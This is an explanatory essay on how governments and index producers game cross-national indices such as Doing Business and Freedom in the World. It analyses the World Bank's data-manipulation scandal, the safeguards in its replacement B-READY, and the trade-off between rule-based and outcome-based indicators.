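# Which design features make cross-national indices harder to game

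## What does it mean to game a country index?

A country index is a published score that puts countries on one scale for something too broad to measure directly, such as democracy, competitiveness or the rule of law. International organisations, campaign groups, private firms and some states produce these scores, usually every year. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a technical guide by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2006 review that listed more than 160 such indices. Governments care about the results mainly because they are repeatedly compared with other countries. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Global Performance Indicators*, treat this comparison, and the concern about reputation it creates, as the most important source of an index's influence.

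Gaming a country index means raising a country's score without a matching improvement in what the index is meant to measure. Governments do it, and occasionally the organisation that publishes the index does too. Index producers have responded with design features ranging from secret test questions to surveys that the rated government does not control. How well these features work also matters for future indices. For instance, a measure of how much influence people keep over systems run by AI would also give governments and companies a reason to game it.

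### From a question to a score

The smallest part of an index is the item, a single question put to an expert, a survey respondent or a pupil. Freedom in the World, which the American organisation Freedom House has published since 1973, has 25 items, such as whether the judiciary is independent. Freedom House's analysts score each item from 0 to 4, so a country can get up to 100 points. India's score fell from 77 in 2018 to 66 in 2022. In their critical working paper *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices*, Sanyal and Arora (2022), two economic advisers to the Indian government, trace this fall to lower marks on ten items.

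Other indices draw on official records or surveys as well as on experts' answers. Any one measured quantity that enters an index, whether a literacy rate or an average of expert ratings, is an indicator. The producer, meaning the organisation that compiles and publishes the index, converts the indicators to a common scale and combines them. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum:

$$CI_c = \sum_q w_q I_{q,c}$$

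Here $I_{q,c}$ is country $c$'s value on indicator $q$ after conversion, $w_q$ is the weight of that indicator, and $CI_c$ is the country's index score. A government that knows the weights can work out which indicator yields the most points for the least effort.

An index score passes through six stages: choice of items, supply of data, scoring, aggregation, publication and use. In *Overview of corruption in the production of statistics*, Rahman (2020) observes that breaches of integrity take different forms at different stages of data processing. The same is true of indices.

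**Choice of items.** Governments can try to influence what an index measures before any data are collected. In December 2024 The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative outlet, described a government programme to track and influence more than 30 international indices, partly by lobbying publishers to change their methods. According to files the outlet obtained, the school education department wanted adult literacy dropped from the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. A senior law ministry official asked other ministries to propose measures, such as GDP growth, that would better reflect India's progress.

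Pressing for a different definition is not always dishonest. For *Many shades of wrong*, a study of how governments manipulate economic statistics, Aragão and Linsi (2022) obtained a letter in which Brazil's finance minister asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to change how it counted Brazilian public debt. The debt in 2012 was 58.7% of GDP under the central bank's definition and 68% under the IMF's. An influential paper had just put the safe limit for developing countries at 60%, so the motive is fairly clear. Yet Aragão and Linsi think the minister's technical argument was valid. The IMF acknowledged the point in an appendix but kept its own definition.

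Governments can game an index through the data they supply, because many indices rely on official statistics and governments hold most of the inputs. Aragão and Linsi describe how Argentina's government tried several methods in turn to manipulate its inflation figures. By 2007, 39% of the country's public debt carried payments tied to the official inflation rate, so a lower rate saved the government money. In May 2006 Guillermo Moreno, the secretary of domestic trade, pressed the statisticians to reveal which products they priced and in which shops. With that list he could have put pressure on only those shops, and the statisticians would have produced a misleading figure even though their calculations were correct. They refused, as they were legally entitled to do.

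In January 2007 the government replaced the head of the price department. Her successor's team switched to a health insurance plan whose price changed less, took hotel prices from a government secretariat instead of surveying hotels, and left out foods with "abnormal" price changes. Later it removed every price that had risen by more than 15% and filled the gaps from other sources, mainly prices that the commerce secretary had agreed with business associations. The government first tried to change only the measured prices, then chose what entered the sample, and finally came close to setting the index figure itself. A school system can manipulate the sample in a test by leaving out weak pupils, and there have been doubts about whether this affected Catalonia's results in the international PISA test.

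When people score the countries in an index, a government can pressure them. The Indian files named seven India-based researchers who had contributed to the Democracy Index, and the Indian High Commission in London had orders to make "discreet inquiries" with the index's staff. Identifying raters is not pressure in itself, but a government would find it hard to pressure them without first knowing who they are.

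During **aggregation and publication**, the producer itself can manipulate the index. World Bank staff altered country data in Doing Business, the bank's ranking of business regulation. A more recent allegation is unproven. Nairametrics (2025) relayed a Swiss newspaper's report that Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, had adjusted country rankings in the Forum's Global Competitiveness Report for political reasons. The claim rested on preliminary findings from an internal investigation, which *Fortune* reported had been leaked (Lazarus, 2025). A month later, the Forum's board announced that the completed investigation had found "no evidence of material wrongdoing" by Schwab (World Economic Forum, 2025).

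**Use.** Scores have consequences at this last stage. Sanyal and Arora point out that democracy indices feed the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators, composite scores that they say account for roughly 18 to 20% of a country's sovereign credit rating. An LSE blog post cites the World Bank's claim that more than 70 countries set up reform committees focused on the Doing Business indicators. A government can also interfere with use directly, by discrediting an index or offering a more favourable one. According to The Reporters' Collective, the Indian programme ultimately aims to produce home-made indices.

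### Gaming, improvement and honest error

Outright falsification, the form of gaming most people imagine, was rare in the three countries that Aragão and Linsi studied. They distinguish four methods of gaming. A government may force statisticians to publish a number they know to be wrong. It may push them towards a convenient guess when nobody knows the true number. It may exploit the choice of methods that international standards allow. Or it may rearrange its affairs so that a correct calculation gives a flattering result.

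Brazil used the last of these between 2012 and 2014. Public banks paid unemployment benefits and subsidies on the government's behalf, and the government delayed reimbursing them. The headline deficit covered only cash that the treasury had paid, so the spending did not appear in it. Every figure followed the rules, and detailed accounts recorded the delayed payments. It was still gaming, because the public finances were no healthier than before.

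Honest error is hard to separate from gaming because there is often no single right number. Aragão and Linsi cite a calculation for Denmark in which one component of foreign investment ranged from 22 to 156% of GDP, depending on which internationally accepted method the statistician picked. That is an extreme case, in a country with excellent statistics. In Greece, ignorance was as much of a problem as the choice of methods. The official figure for the 2009 deficit began as a forecast of 2% of GDP, then rose to 6% in the middle of that year, 12.7% after the October election and finally 15.4%. Aragão and Linsi give a more mixed account than the many commentators who concluded that Greek officials had simply lied. They point to weak budgeting capacity, unplanned spending in an election year, and a collapse in revenue that by some estimates explains up to half of the revision. Officials probably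 knew that their forecasts were at or below the bottom of the plausible range, but probably not how far below.

Two comparisons help identify gaming. The first compares the score with the underlying condition. If businesses find it easier to register, or pupils read better, a higher score reflects a real improvement even if the motive was vanity. The second compares the published number with the one that independent statisticians or raters would have produced without pressure. Over time, honest mistakes should fall on both sides of that number, whereas gaming pushes in one direction. In the European Union, several studies that Aragão and Linsi review found that first releases of public debt figures tend to be too low. A single bad year, such as Greece's 2009, is not enough to establish gaming, because a recession also pushes every revision in the same direction.

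Scores go wrong under pressure for a general reason known as Goodhart's law, which the British economist Charles Goodhart formulated in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, that a regularity observed in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns real regularities. These regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. For example, quick registration of new firms may well go together with good regulation in general, as long as nobody is rewarding quick registration. Once ministers earn points for it, they have a reason to speed up that one procedure, and its speed becomes a weaker indicator of how good the rest of regulation is.

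### When gaming pays

A simple rule makes the incentives explicit. Let $g$ be what a government gains from a higher score, $c$ the cost of gaming, $p$ the probability of detection and $f$ the penalty on detection. Assume that exposure also wipes out the gain. A government that weighs these up will game when

$$(1-p)g > c + pf$$

The left side is the expected gain. On the right stand the cost, which the government pays in either case, and the expected penalty.

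Suppose a better score is worth 100 (in millions of saved interest, say), gaming costs 10, the penalty is 50 and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected gain is 80 and the expected cost is 10 + 10 = 20, so the government can expect to come out 60 ahead by gaming. Any one of four changes would make it indifferent: raising the chance of detection from 20% to 60%, raising the cost of gaming from 10 to 70, raising the penalty from 50 to 350, or cutting the value of the better score from 100 to 25. Harsher penalties therefore do little to deter gaming when the chance of detection is low.

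Every design feature against gaming changes one of these four quantities. Secret questions raise $c$, and so does a large panel of raters, because there are more people to pressure. An independent survey raises $p$. Publishing the uncertainty in the scores lowers $g$, at least where readers stop treating a rise of two ranks as news. The penalty $f$ is mostly outside the producer's control. The IMF could censure Argentina over its data, but a small research institute can do little more than drop a country from its table.

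When a government openly and legally changes only what the index measures, there may be nothing to expose. The penalty is then close to zero, the gain survives publicity, and the condition reduces to $g > c$. Better detection does not help against this kind of gaming, but making the narrow change as costly as the real one does, and so does making the score worth less.

Real governments also misjudge the quantities. Brazil's delayed payments peaked at less than 0.8% of GDP, but they contributed to higher interest rates and lost credibility, and were the basis of the charges on which Congress removed President Dilma Rousseff in August 2016. Argentina's government used the years of understated inflation to pay down a large share of the indexed debt cheaply, and the full loss of trust in the country's statistics came later. A minister facing an election may care much more about $g$ this year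 than about $f$ in five years. Several of the studies that Aragão and Linsi review find stronger signs of manipulation before elections.

### What counts as evidence

Three kinds of evidence can help show whether somebody gamed a score. One is exposed manipulation, documented in court papers, leaked files or testimony. It reveals who did what and shows intent more clearly than any other evidence, but it reveals little about how common manipulation is. Aragão and Linsi warn that their own cases can't be used to infer frequency, because they chose governments that had been caught.

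Comparing official figures with an independent measure can reveal signs of gaming by governments that nobody has caught. Argentina's official index for Greater Buenos Aires moved closely with the separately calculated indices of Rosario and Santa Fe until 2007, and then fell systematically below them. But the independent measure may itself be misleading. Comparisons with electricity use suggest that Chinese provinces overstate their growth, while one comparison with night-time light seen from satellites suggests that China's national figures understate growth.

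The remaining kind of evidence is an unusual pattern inside the data. Some developing countries' reported incomes per head cluster around the thresholds that decide access to World Bank aid. Balance-of-payments figures from countries in economic distress depart from Benford's law, which describes how often each digit from 1 to 9 appears as the first digit in many natural data sets. Such patterns raise suspicion but don't identify a culprit, and most of the biases this research has detected are modest. Argentina is a convincing case because testimony, court documents and a widening gap all point to the same office in the same month.

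None of this is a controlled comparison of index designs, which would randomly assign rival designs to similar regions or schools and measure how much gaming followed under each. The studies in Aragão and Linsi's review rely on traces of gaming in figures that governments had already published. They can establish that gaming took place under a given design, but whether a different design would have prevented it has to be inferred from the mechanism and from what changed when a producer altered its method.

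A clean record is also weak evidence, as the decision rule shows. An index may have no known scandal because its design makes gaming hard, because nobody has looked, or because the score mattered too little to game. India's government was divided over how much the Democracy Index mattered. The cabinet secretary ordered ministries to improve the country's standing on such indices, and Sanyal and Arora argued that credit ratings depended on them. The department in charge of the Democracy Index dismissed it as having "low direct value". Most officials skipped a meeting about it in June 2021, and the department then tried and failed to hand the job to somebody else.

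## How was Doing Business manipulated, and what did its replacement change?

In 2017 and 2019, World Bank staff altered the data on four countries in Doing Business, the Bank's yearly ranking of business regulation. The case is unusually well documented because the Bank published its auditors' findings and an outside law firm's report. The Bank then built a second index on the same subject, Business Ready (B-READY), so each failure of the old design can be compared with the corresponding part of the new one.

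### One imaginary company, one rank

Every year the Doing Business team sent questionnaires to local experts in each country. The experts described what an imaginary small or medium-sized limited liability company would have to do to register, get a building permit, connect to the electricity grid or pay its taxes. The company was much the same everywhere, so the team could compare the answers. For registration, the team recorded the number of procedures, the days they took, their cost and the minimum capital the founders had to pay in. For credit, it awarded up to 12 points for the strength of legal rights.

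Critics at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, objected that Doing Business relied on a small number of experts, mostly lawyers, consultants or officials, who described how the rules would apply if everyone followed the law strictly. It therefore consisted largely of rule indicators, which measure what the law says, rather than outcome indicators, which measure what happens in practice. Law and practice differ widely in many countries.

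*Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), by the World Bank's auditors, describes the rest of the process. About 60 staff and consultants turned some 490,000 data points a year into 41 indicators on ten topics and ranked 190 economies. Within the team, the topic's leader, a reviewer from another topic and a data manager all had to approve each set of figures. The team then discussed the data with its managers, circulated the draft across the Bank for comment, made corrections and published the report.

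Turning scores into one overall rank magnified small differences. In the draft of the 2018 edition, China's score rose, but it fell seven places because countries close to it in the ranking had improved more. An increase of less than one point later moved China back up all seven places.

### Nine changes to four countries

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the affair for the Bank's board. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), drew on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The corrected results below come from that report and from Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*.

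| Country | Edition | What staff changed | Published result | Corrected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | One figure each for starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | One more point for legal rights, less time to comply with value added tax | First among the most improved | Not first |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | A tax figure, to match the Saudi change | No effect on overall rank | Same rank |
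| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Three reforms left uncounted | Not among the most improved | Among the ten most improved |

In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital. Senior Chinese officials complained repeatedly that their country's rank of 78 did not reflect its reforms, though Machen and colleagues stress that they do not accuse any government official of misconduct. On 16 October a leader of the Doing Business team approved the final report, with China in 85th place, and sent it to the printer.

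The next day aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team's leaders to discuss how China might rank higher. The aides asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong, which was ranked separately, in fifth place. That would have put China 70th. One aide then asked about adding Macao too, but the team had no data on it. On 18 October Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the matter and ruled out adding Hong Kong for political reasons. Somebody suggested counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai instead of a weighted average of the two. This would not have helped, because it would also have lifted countries ranked near China.

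After running out of changes to the method, a small group of team leaders searched the data for reasonably questionable points that they could change with the "least damage" elsewhere. They found a Chinese law on secured transactions whose effect experts disagreed about. No other country had a similar law, so the team could raise China's score for it without changing any other country's. Two more changes of this kind brought China back to 78th.

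A change of method shows up in many countries' scores, whereas a change to one disputed figure affects a single country and is easy to excuse. That explains why the group settled on changing disputed figures. It also means that the easiest figures to manipulate are those on which honest experts disagree.

Nobody seriously disputes that staff changed the figures, but people disagree about who was responsible. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that Kim ordered the changes, but think his aides were probably pursuing a result they believed he wanted. They hold that Georgieva and her adviser Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, pressed for specific changes. Djankov denied any role in revising the report, but emails and building access records contradicted him. Georgieva rejected the findings about her in a statement that niepelt.ch's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia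 Rankings* reproduces. The board of the IMF, which she led by then, later cleared her of an "improper role", as TruePublica's *How countries gamed the World Bank's business rankings* reports.

Two years later, the draft list of most improved economies had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the department that produced the index, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down. He first sent an employee to Jordan to check its reforms, and the employee reported that the data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on reforms, including some that Doing Business measured, and Djankov had publicly predicted that the country would do well.

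In Azerbaijan's case, the manipulation lowered the score instead of raising it. Djankov suspected the government of influencing the private experts who answered the questionnaires. The team checked and confirmed most of the reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway, which lowered the country's score by nearly two points. He also brought forward a change in how the index scored the protection of minority investors, after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The Bank's management later called that change technically sound but badly timed. His suspicion may have been reasonable, but the Bank had no written procedure for a country whose experts might have been coached, so the decision depended on one director's opinion.

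### Why three layers of review failed

The Doing Business team made 112 changes to the data in the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulating the drafts. The World Bank's auditors found no documented approval by senior managers for any of these changes. They also found no adequate written reason for nine of them, which were the manipulated figures.

Five of the nine had gone through all three layers of internal review. The reviewers belonged to the same team and answered to the same managers, so three reviews provided little more protection than one. Staff manipulated figures in both the 2018 and 2020 editions, even though the share of topic-and-country entries circulated without full review fell from 37% to 0.05%.

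The software did little to prevent manipulation either. The team locked the data before circulating them, but eleven people, including analysts and IT staff, could unlock a given country's data. When they did, the system neither alerted the managers nor kept a record.

Of the 15 team members whom the auditors interviewed, nine reported pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done it. Many had good reason to keep quiet. Some worked on short contracts and would have risked their right to stay in the United States. Djankov had also told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would find out who complained. The manipulation came to light only after he had left. In April 2020 somebody raised concerns in an anonymous staff survey, the acting chief economist asked the team to report any pressure, and in June the eight came forward. The probability of detection, which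 is part of the rule for when gaming is worthwhile, depended almost entirely on whether frightened employees would talk, and they stayed silent for more than two and a half years after the changes to China's data.

Staff could also have moved countries' ranks without altering any data, by changing the method. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the Bank, apologised to Chile for changes of method that had pushed its rank down under one president, up under the next and down again when the first returned. Researchers at the Center for Global Development illustrated his point by recalculating the ranks for 2006 to 2018 with a constant method and a constant set of countries. Chile's laws had barely changed. Romer hinted at a political motive, which a recalculation can't confirm. In *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal*, he treats the later findings as proof that he had been right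 to worry about how easily staff could manipulate the ranks.

### What B-READY measures

The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 and launched B-READY in October 2024. The new index has ten topics that follow a company from its founding to its closure: business entry, business location, utility services, labour, financial services, international trade, taxation, dispute resolution, market competition and insolvency. Each topic has three pillars. "Regulatory framework" covers the quality of the rules, "public services" covers what the state provides to help firms follow them, and "operational efficiency" covers what happens in practice. For business entry, the pillars cover good registration rules, a working online registry, and the time and money it takes to register. A topic score is the average of its three pillar scores, so good laws alone can earn a country only a third of the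 points.

Private-sector experts answer the questions on rules and public services, usually three to five for each questionnaire. The team normally scores the median answer, the one in the middle. If five experts put the time to register a company at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 20 days, the median is 14. If a government persuades the last two to say 3 days instead, the median falls only to 10, whereas the average would fall from 14.4 to 8.4. If it also persuades the expert who said 14, the median drops to 3. The median protects the score against a minority of false answers, but with three to five experts, a majority is only two or three people.

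The largest change in the design is that most of the data on operational efficiency now come from the World Bank Enterprise Surveys, in which private contractors interview the owners and top managers of a representative sample of registered firms. The sample ranges from 150 firms in a small economy to more than 1,000 in a large one. To falsify a result, a government would have to influence a large share of these interviews. However, the surveys reach each economy only once every three years, so a real improvement or decline may take that long to show. They also leave out unregistered firms, which may be most firms in poor countries.

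The World Bank relies on experts rather than firm surveys even for operational efficiency in business entry and insolvency. A firm registers only once, perhaps decades ago, and few of the firms in a sample have been through insolvency. The Bank says special surveys on these topics would be too expensive.

The second edition, the World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025), covers 101 economies, twice as many as the first. It uses answers from about 58,000 firms and almost 5,000 experts, an average of about 570 firms and 50 experts per economy. The Bank has promised a third edition with 164 economies by the end of 2026. In June 2026, its project page still listed the 2025 edition as the latest.

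The World Bank has announced some changes of method for the third edition. In the questions on business entry, the standard foreign company now has a fixed capital of $500,000 instead of ten times national income per head, with five shareholders and twelve employees. The domestic company has five shareholders and five employees. These changes define the hypothetical companies more precisely, but they can also move a country's score when nothing in the country has changed. The 2025 report warns that differences between editions may come from reforms, wider coverage or refinements of method. Chile's problem could therefore return, although anyone can now check for it in the published data.

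### Is it the same index under a new name?

The Bretton Woods Project, a British group that monitors the World Bank and the IMF, reports in *World Bank embarks on pilot phase of Business Ready project* (2024) that some critics of the Bank regard B-READY as "label washing". It also quotes the charge that the index encourages a race to the bottom in labour standards. The Oakland Institute, an American think tank, objects in *Be Ready to Further Corporate Exploitation* that countries lose points if they regulate trade or restrict companies' access to land. It adds that the United States was the only funder of Doing Business, through a trust fund that still had almost $14 million unspent in June 2023, and that the decision to continue therefore lay more with the American government than with the Bank.

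The Bank responds that it has changed both the purpose and the method. B-READY awards some points for what makes it easier for a firm to operate and others for benefits to society, such as environmental protection, competition and workers' welfare. Many of the labour indicators follow International Labour Organization standards. According to the notes in Bretton Woods Project's *The B-Ready Project* (2023), the director responsible for the index argued that the private sector includes far more than big corporations and provides 90% of jobs in developing countries.

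Calling the replacement a "rebrand" seems unfair to its method, which includes surveys of tens of thousands of firms, whereas Doing Business asked a few lawyers about an imaginary company. The objection to the index's purpose is harder to dismiss. Limits on firing, for example, earn no points for social benefit, because the Bank holds that they may help people with formal jobs at the expense of the unemployed. A trade union might reasonably disagree. A country could then gain or lose points for reasons its workers reject, even if every figure in the index were correct. Protections against falsified data would not prevent this.

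### The safeguards, one by one

The Bank sets out B-READY's protections in a public *Manual and Guide*. Several follow recommendations that the auditors and WilmerHale made after the scandal.

Lobbying by governments preceded the changes to China's data in Doing Business. Under its replacement, B-READY, only private experts' answers normally count towards the score. Governments may fill in the same questionnaires, but the B-READY team uses their answers only as a cross-check. If the two disagree, the team asks the private experts to review their answers, which they may keep. The World Bank's *Business Ready (B-READY) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) lists an exception for questions that only public bodies can answer.

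Governments have every reason to contest figures that are too harsh and none to contest figures that are too favorable, so the cross-check will tend to correct errors in only one direction. A government that exaggerates can also have the experts on its country questioned again without facing any penalty. How much this matters depends on how often those experts change their answers, a rate the Bank could publish.

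B-READY's written approval steps address the problem in Azerbaijan's case. Djankov defended the decision to leave out the country's reforms by citing an unwritten "Uzbekistan Protocol", which some of his colleagues had never heard of. Staff believed that his late change of method broke the Bank's policy, but nobody could produce a rule that forbade it. With written procedures, an employee can at least point to the one a manager is breaking, but might not do so if the manager is the chief executive.

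The auditors and the lawyers favoured somewhat different remedies for late changes. Under the plan that management agreed with the auditors, the Doing Business team would send any late change to everyone who had seen the draft, at least two weeks before publication. Machen and colleagues suggested keeping the ranks within the team until the report was final. Wide circulation makes an odd change more likely to be noticed, but it also gives powerful people time to object to a result they dislike. The pressure over China began in earnest once the president's office had seen the draft ranks. Circulating the underlying answers without the scores could avoid this problem.

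B-READY's data system restricts access, keeps earlier versions and records changes. This directly addresses a weakness in Doing Business, where eleven people could unlock the data without leaving a trace. In the China case, such a record would have shown who changed which figures three days after the report had gone to the printer. It would not have shown why, and it would have helped only if someone outside the chain of command had read it.

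Public data and replication let outsiders do some of the checking. The Bank promises to publish all the detailed data behind B-READY, with tools to recalculate every result. A researcher can find an error in the formulas or measure what a change of method did to each country. However, replication starts from the published figures. If B-READY staff raised one country's points for a disputed law before publication, a perfect replication would give exactly the false score. A local lawyer who looked up that law might notice, so detailed data still raise the chance of detection, though mostly for people who know the country well. (Publishing the method also helps governments find the cheapest points, which is a separate argument.)

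The Bank also no longer publishes an overall rank. It publishes scores for each pillar and topic and sorts economies into five groups of equal size. With the 190 economies of Doing Business, the third group would have covered places 77 to 114. China would have been in that group at either 78th or 85th, so Georgieva's staff would have had no drop between groups to prevent. The incentive to manipulate scores is now strongest near the boundaries, where a fraction of a point can still move an economy into a different group. Some incentive remains elsewhere because officials can calculate ranks from the published scores.

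### What could still go wrong

A Bank president who wanted a better result for an important member government would find B-READY harder to manipulate than Doing Business, but manipulation would still be possible. The department that produced Doing Business also produces B-READY, and the governments it scores own the Bank. Ethics specialists now work with the team, but they are also Bank employees. Machen and colleagues recommended routine audits by someone outside the team, which would probably do more to prevent manipulation than another layer of approval within it.

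Some conflict of interest over advice also remains. The Bank had already stopped Doing Business staff from advising governments on the indicators they measured, but other departments kept selling advice and wanted evidence that it worked. Employees said that colleagues lobbied them on behalf of countries those colleagues were advising. The 2025 report lists supporting the Bank's advisory services as one use of B-READY, so staff who advise governments still have a reason to care about the scores.

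The choice of experts is another way to manipulate scores. The team screens experts for independence and experience, but it selects no more than five for each questionnaire, and a small country may have few insolvency lawyers to choose from. Somebody who wanted a higher score could pick experts likely to answer favorably without altering any answers, so a record of changes would not reveal it. Governments could also try to influence the experts directly, as Djankov suspected in Azerbaijan, and they would need to reach fewer people for business entry and insolvency than for topics with a firm survey.

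A government could also game the business entry score without altering the data. The experts report the time and cost for the most common type of limited company, with a known number of shareholders and employees, in the largest business city. A government could open a fast counter there for only those companies and leave the process unchanged for everyone else. The score would rise even though the experts answered truthfully and the audit trail was clean.

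## Are outcomes harder to fake than rules?

Law and practice can differ widely, and so can rule and outcome indicators, as construction permits in India show. According to Doing Business, a company that followed every rule in 2014 would have needed about 180 days to get a permit. Firms that had obtained one reported an average of 33 days in the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys. Their answers, cited in *Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019), ranged from one day to a year.

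The World Bank's *Data Notes* acknowledge that estimates like the 180 days depend partly on the judgement of the experts who supply them. Reading the law also takes judgement. In Kenya in 2007, an official secrecy act threatened to cancel out the constitutional right to information, so a coder had to decide whether the right really existed. Kaufmann and Kraay (2008), in *Governance Indicators*, give this example and suggest placing indicators on a continuum from rules to outcomes.

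### Cheap to change, easy to check

A government can change a rule with a decree or a vote in parliament. The World Bank saw this as a reason to measure rules. Its *About Doing Business* points out that policy makers control rules directly, so an index of rules can show them which reforms to make. Rules are also easy to verify, since an outsider only needs to read the statute. Kaufmann and Kraay note that this clarity appeals to aid donors who want to tie money to progress.

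Rules are easy to game because a government can pass the exact clause that earns points and then leave it unenforced, which Kaufmann and Kraay call "reform illusion". The law has changed, so there is no false figure to expose.

Laws against corruption show how little an indicator based on rules may reveal. Global Integrity, a non-profit that hires local experts to assess their own countries, covered 41 countries in 2006. Accepting a bribe was illegal in all of them, and all but three had an anti-corruption commission or similar body. Yet the United States ranked 23rd of 207 countries on the Worldwide Governance Indicators' measure of corruption control, and the Democratic Republic of Congo ranked 200th.

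Outcomes are usually harder to change than rules. To shorten the wait that firms report, a government may need more staff in its permit offices, better records and officials who don't hold up files for bribes, and it has to make these improvements in many towns at once. But outcomes are also harder to observe, because someone must find the firms, persuade them to answer and rely on their memories.

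### What firms reported

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, tested how well Doing Business described what firms went through by comparing its estimates with the Enterprise Surveys for three broadly similar procedures: getting permission to operate, getting a construction permit and importing goods. The comparison covered 137 countries outside the OECD, according to African Business' *The real value of the Doing Business reports* (2017). Doing Business gave one estimate per country, while the surveys recorded the experience of many firms in each.

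*How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015), a summary by the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, reports that the median time for a construction permit was 177 days in Doing Business and 30 days in surveys of firms. In Zimbabwe, Doing Business put the time at 566 days, but the typical firm reported about 30. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett conclude that the legal estimate does not summarise firms' experience "even modestly well".

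Some of the gap in the medians may come from differences in coverage. Doing Business assumed a company in the largest business city, while the surveys cover firms in many places. A firm that gave up on its application, or built without a permit, has no waiting time to report. But these differences don't easily explain why firms in the same country reported such different times.

An earlier working paper by the same two economists, *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators* (2010), gives figures for this spread from a smaller sample. Doing Business put the time to start a business in Ecuador at 65 days. Among 265 firms there that had obtained an operating licence, the firm at the 10th percentile had waited one day and the firm at the 90th had waited 60. The economists also compared countries where a construction permit legally took 77 days with countries where it took 601.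 In the stricter countries, the predicted wait was only 2.7 days longer for a fairly fast firm, at the 25th percentile, but 130 days longer for a slow firm, at the 90th.

Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett explain this pattern by arguing that firms in poor countries often operate under "deals" rather than rules. A firm that has the right connections or pays a bribe gets its permit quickly whatever the law says, while others wait. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that in Africa the gap between law and practice grows with the formal burden. Firms there may avoid the official cost of complying, but they still pay to do so.

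The 2010 paper found that, in countries with more than one survey, a cut in the legal time was as likely to come with longer reported waits as with shorter ones. A government could therefore improve its Doing Business score without reducing the waits that firms face. This does not prove that governments cut legal times just for the score, because an honest reform also fails if officials ignore it.

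Rule indicators are also more misleading in some countries than in others. Kaufmann and Kraay report that in industrial countries, the legal ease of starting a business closely matches what firms report. The link is very weak in developing countries, and differences in corruption explain much of the gap. Rule indicators therefore seem least reliable in countries with weak enforcement, where passing a law without enforcing it is also the easiest way to gain points.

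A short wait for a permit can be misleading too, because an office may be fast either because it works well or because nobody reads the plans. Kar and colleagues found that the countries where the largest share of firms got a permit within 15 days included both Malaysia, which they describe as high-performing, and Sudan, which they call a failing state. Where the state was very weak, stricter rules went together with more quick permits, probably because officials stopped trying to apply them. A government that wanted a better survey result could stop checking whether buildings are safe.

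### Why Kaufmann and Kraay want both

Kaufmann and Kraay, who help produce the Worldwide Governance Indicators, argue that rule and outcome indicators make up for each other's weaknesses. A government can change the rules that a rule indicator measures, but often nobody knows whether the change will matter. Outcome indicators measure whether citizens or firms are better off, without identifying which law or office is responsible.

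Kaufmann and Kraay use elections as an example. They compared a 2005 household survey, which asked people in many countries whether their elections were free and fair, with two scores from Global Integrity. One score measured whether a country had legal institutions such as a right to vote and an election monitoring agency. The other measured how well Global Integrity's experts thought those institutions worked. Citizens' opinions had a slightly negative correlation with the legal score and a correlation of 0.46 with the score for practice.

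The legal score could hardly have done well in this comparison, because nearly every country scored close to 100, and an indicator that barely varies can't explain differences in anything else. Every country promised the right to vote, and all but three had an independent monitoring agency by law. This lack of variation is still a serious weakness in an index, because once every government has passed the required laws, the score no longer separates good elections from bad ones.

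Measuring both law and practice also helps to detect gaming. If a country's legal score jumps while its score for practice stays the same for years, the reform may have been for show, or officials may be unable to carry it out. Readers can see this only if the producer publishes the two scores separately. When the scores are averaged, as in B-READY's topic scores, a country still gets points for good laws that nobody applies.

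### What counts against outcomes

Outcomes often depend on things that a government does not control. If an index measures outcomes, a rise in the oil price can lift an exporter's score even when its government has done nothing, and a drought can lower the score of a well-governed country. Including outcomes also makes it circular to ask whether good governance leads to development. Kaufmann and Kraay raised this objection to the Ibrahim Index of African Governance, which at the time included income per head, inflation and infant mortality.

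Outcome indicators also take longer to reflect a reform. A new law can raise a country's score on a rule indicator in the next edition of an index. The Enterprise Surveys, by contrast, cover permits that firms sought over the previous two years. A minister who expects to be in office for only two more years has little reason to wait for the result.

When the figures do arrive, they may be hard to interpret. *Doing Business in India* (Lillehaugen and Vaishnav, 2017) compared the World Bank's 2014 survey of Indian manufacturers with an Indian institute's survey two years later. The reported wait for a construction permit had risen from 31 to 52 days. Permit offices might have become slower, but the longer wait could equally be a sign of progress if officials had begun to enforce the rules or a crackdown had closed off a corrupt short cut. The two surveys also used different methods. Only 390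 of the 9,281 manufacturers in the World Bank's survey had applied for a construction permit, and the later figure came from 100 firms.

Their figures for electricity, by contrast, show the Doing Business estimate of the time to get connected falling by half between 2014 and 2016, from 102 days to about 50. Firms had already reported a wait of about 55 days in 2014, so for them the improvement was around five days. The reform may well have helped firms that followed the full legal procedure. But anyone who looked only at Doing Business would have thought the typical firm now waited seven weeks less.

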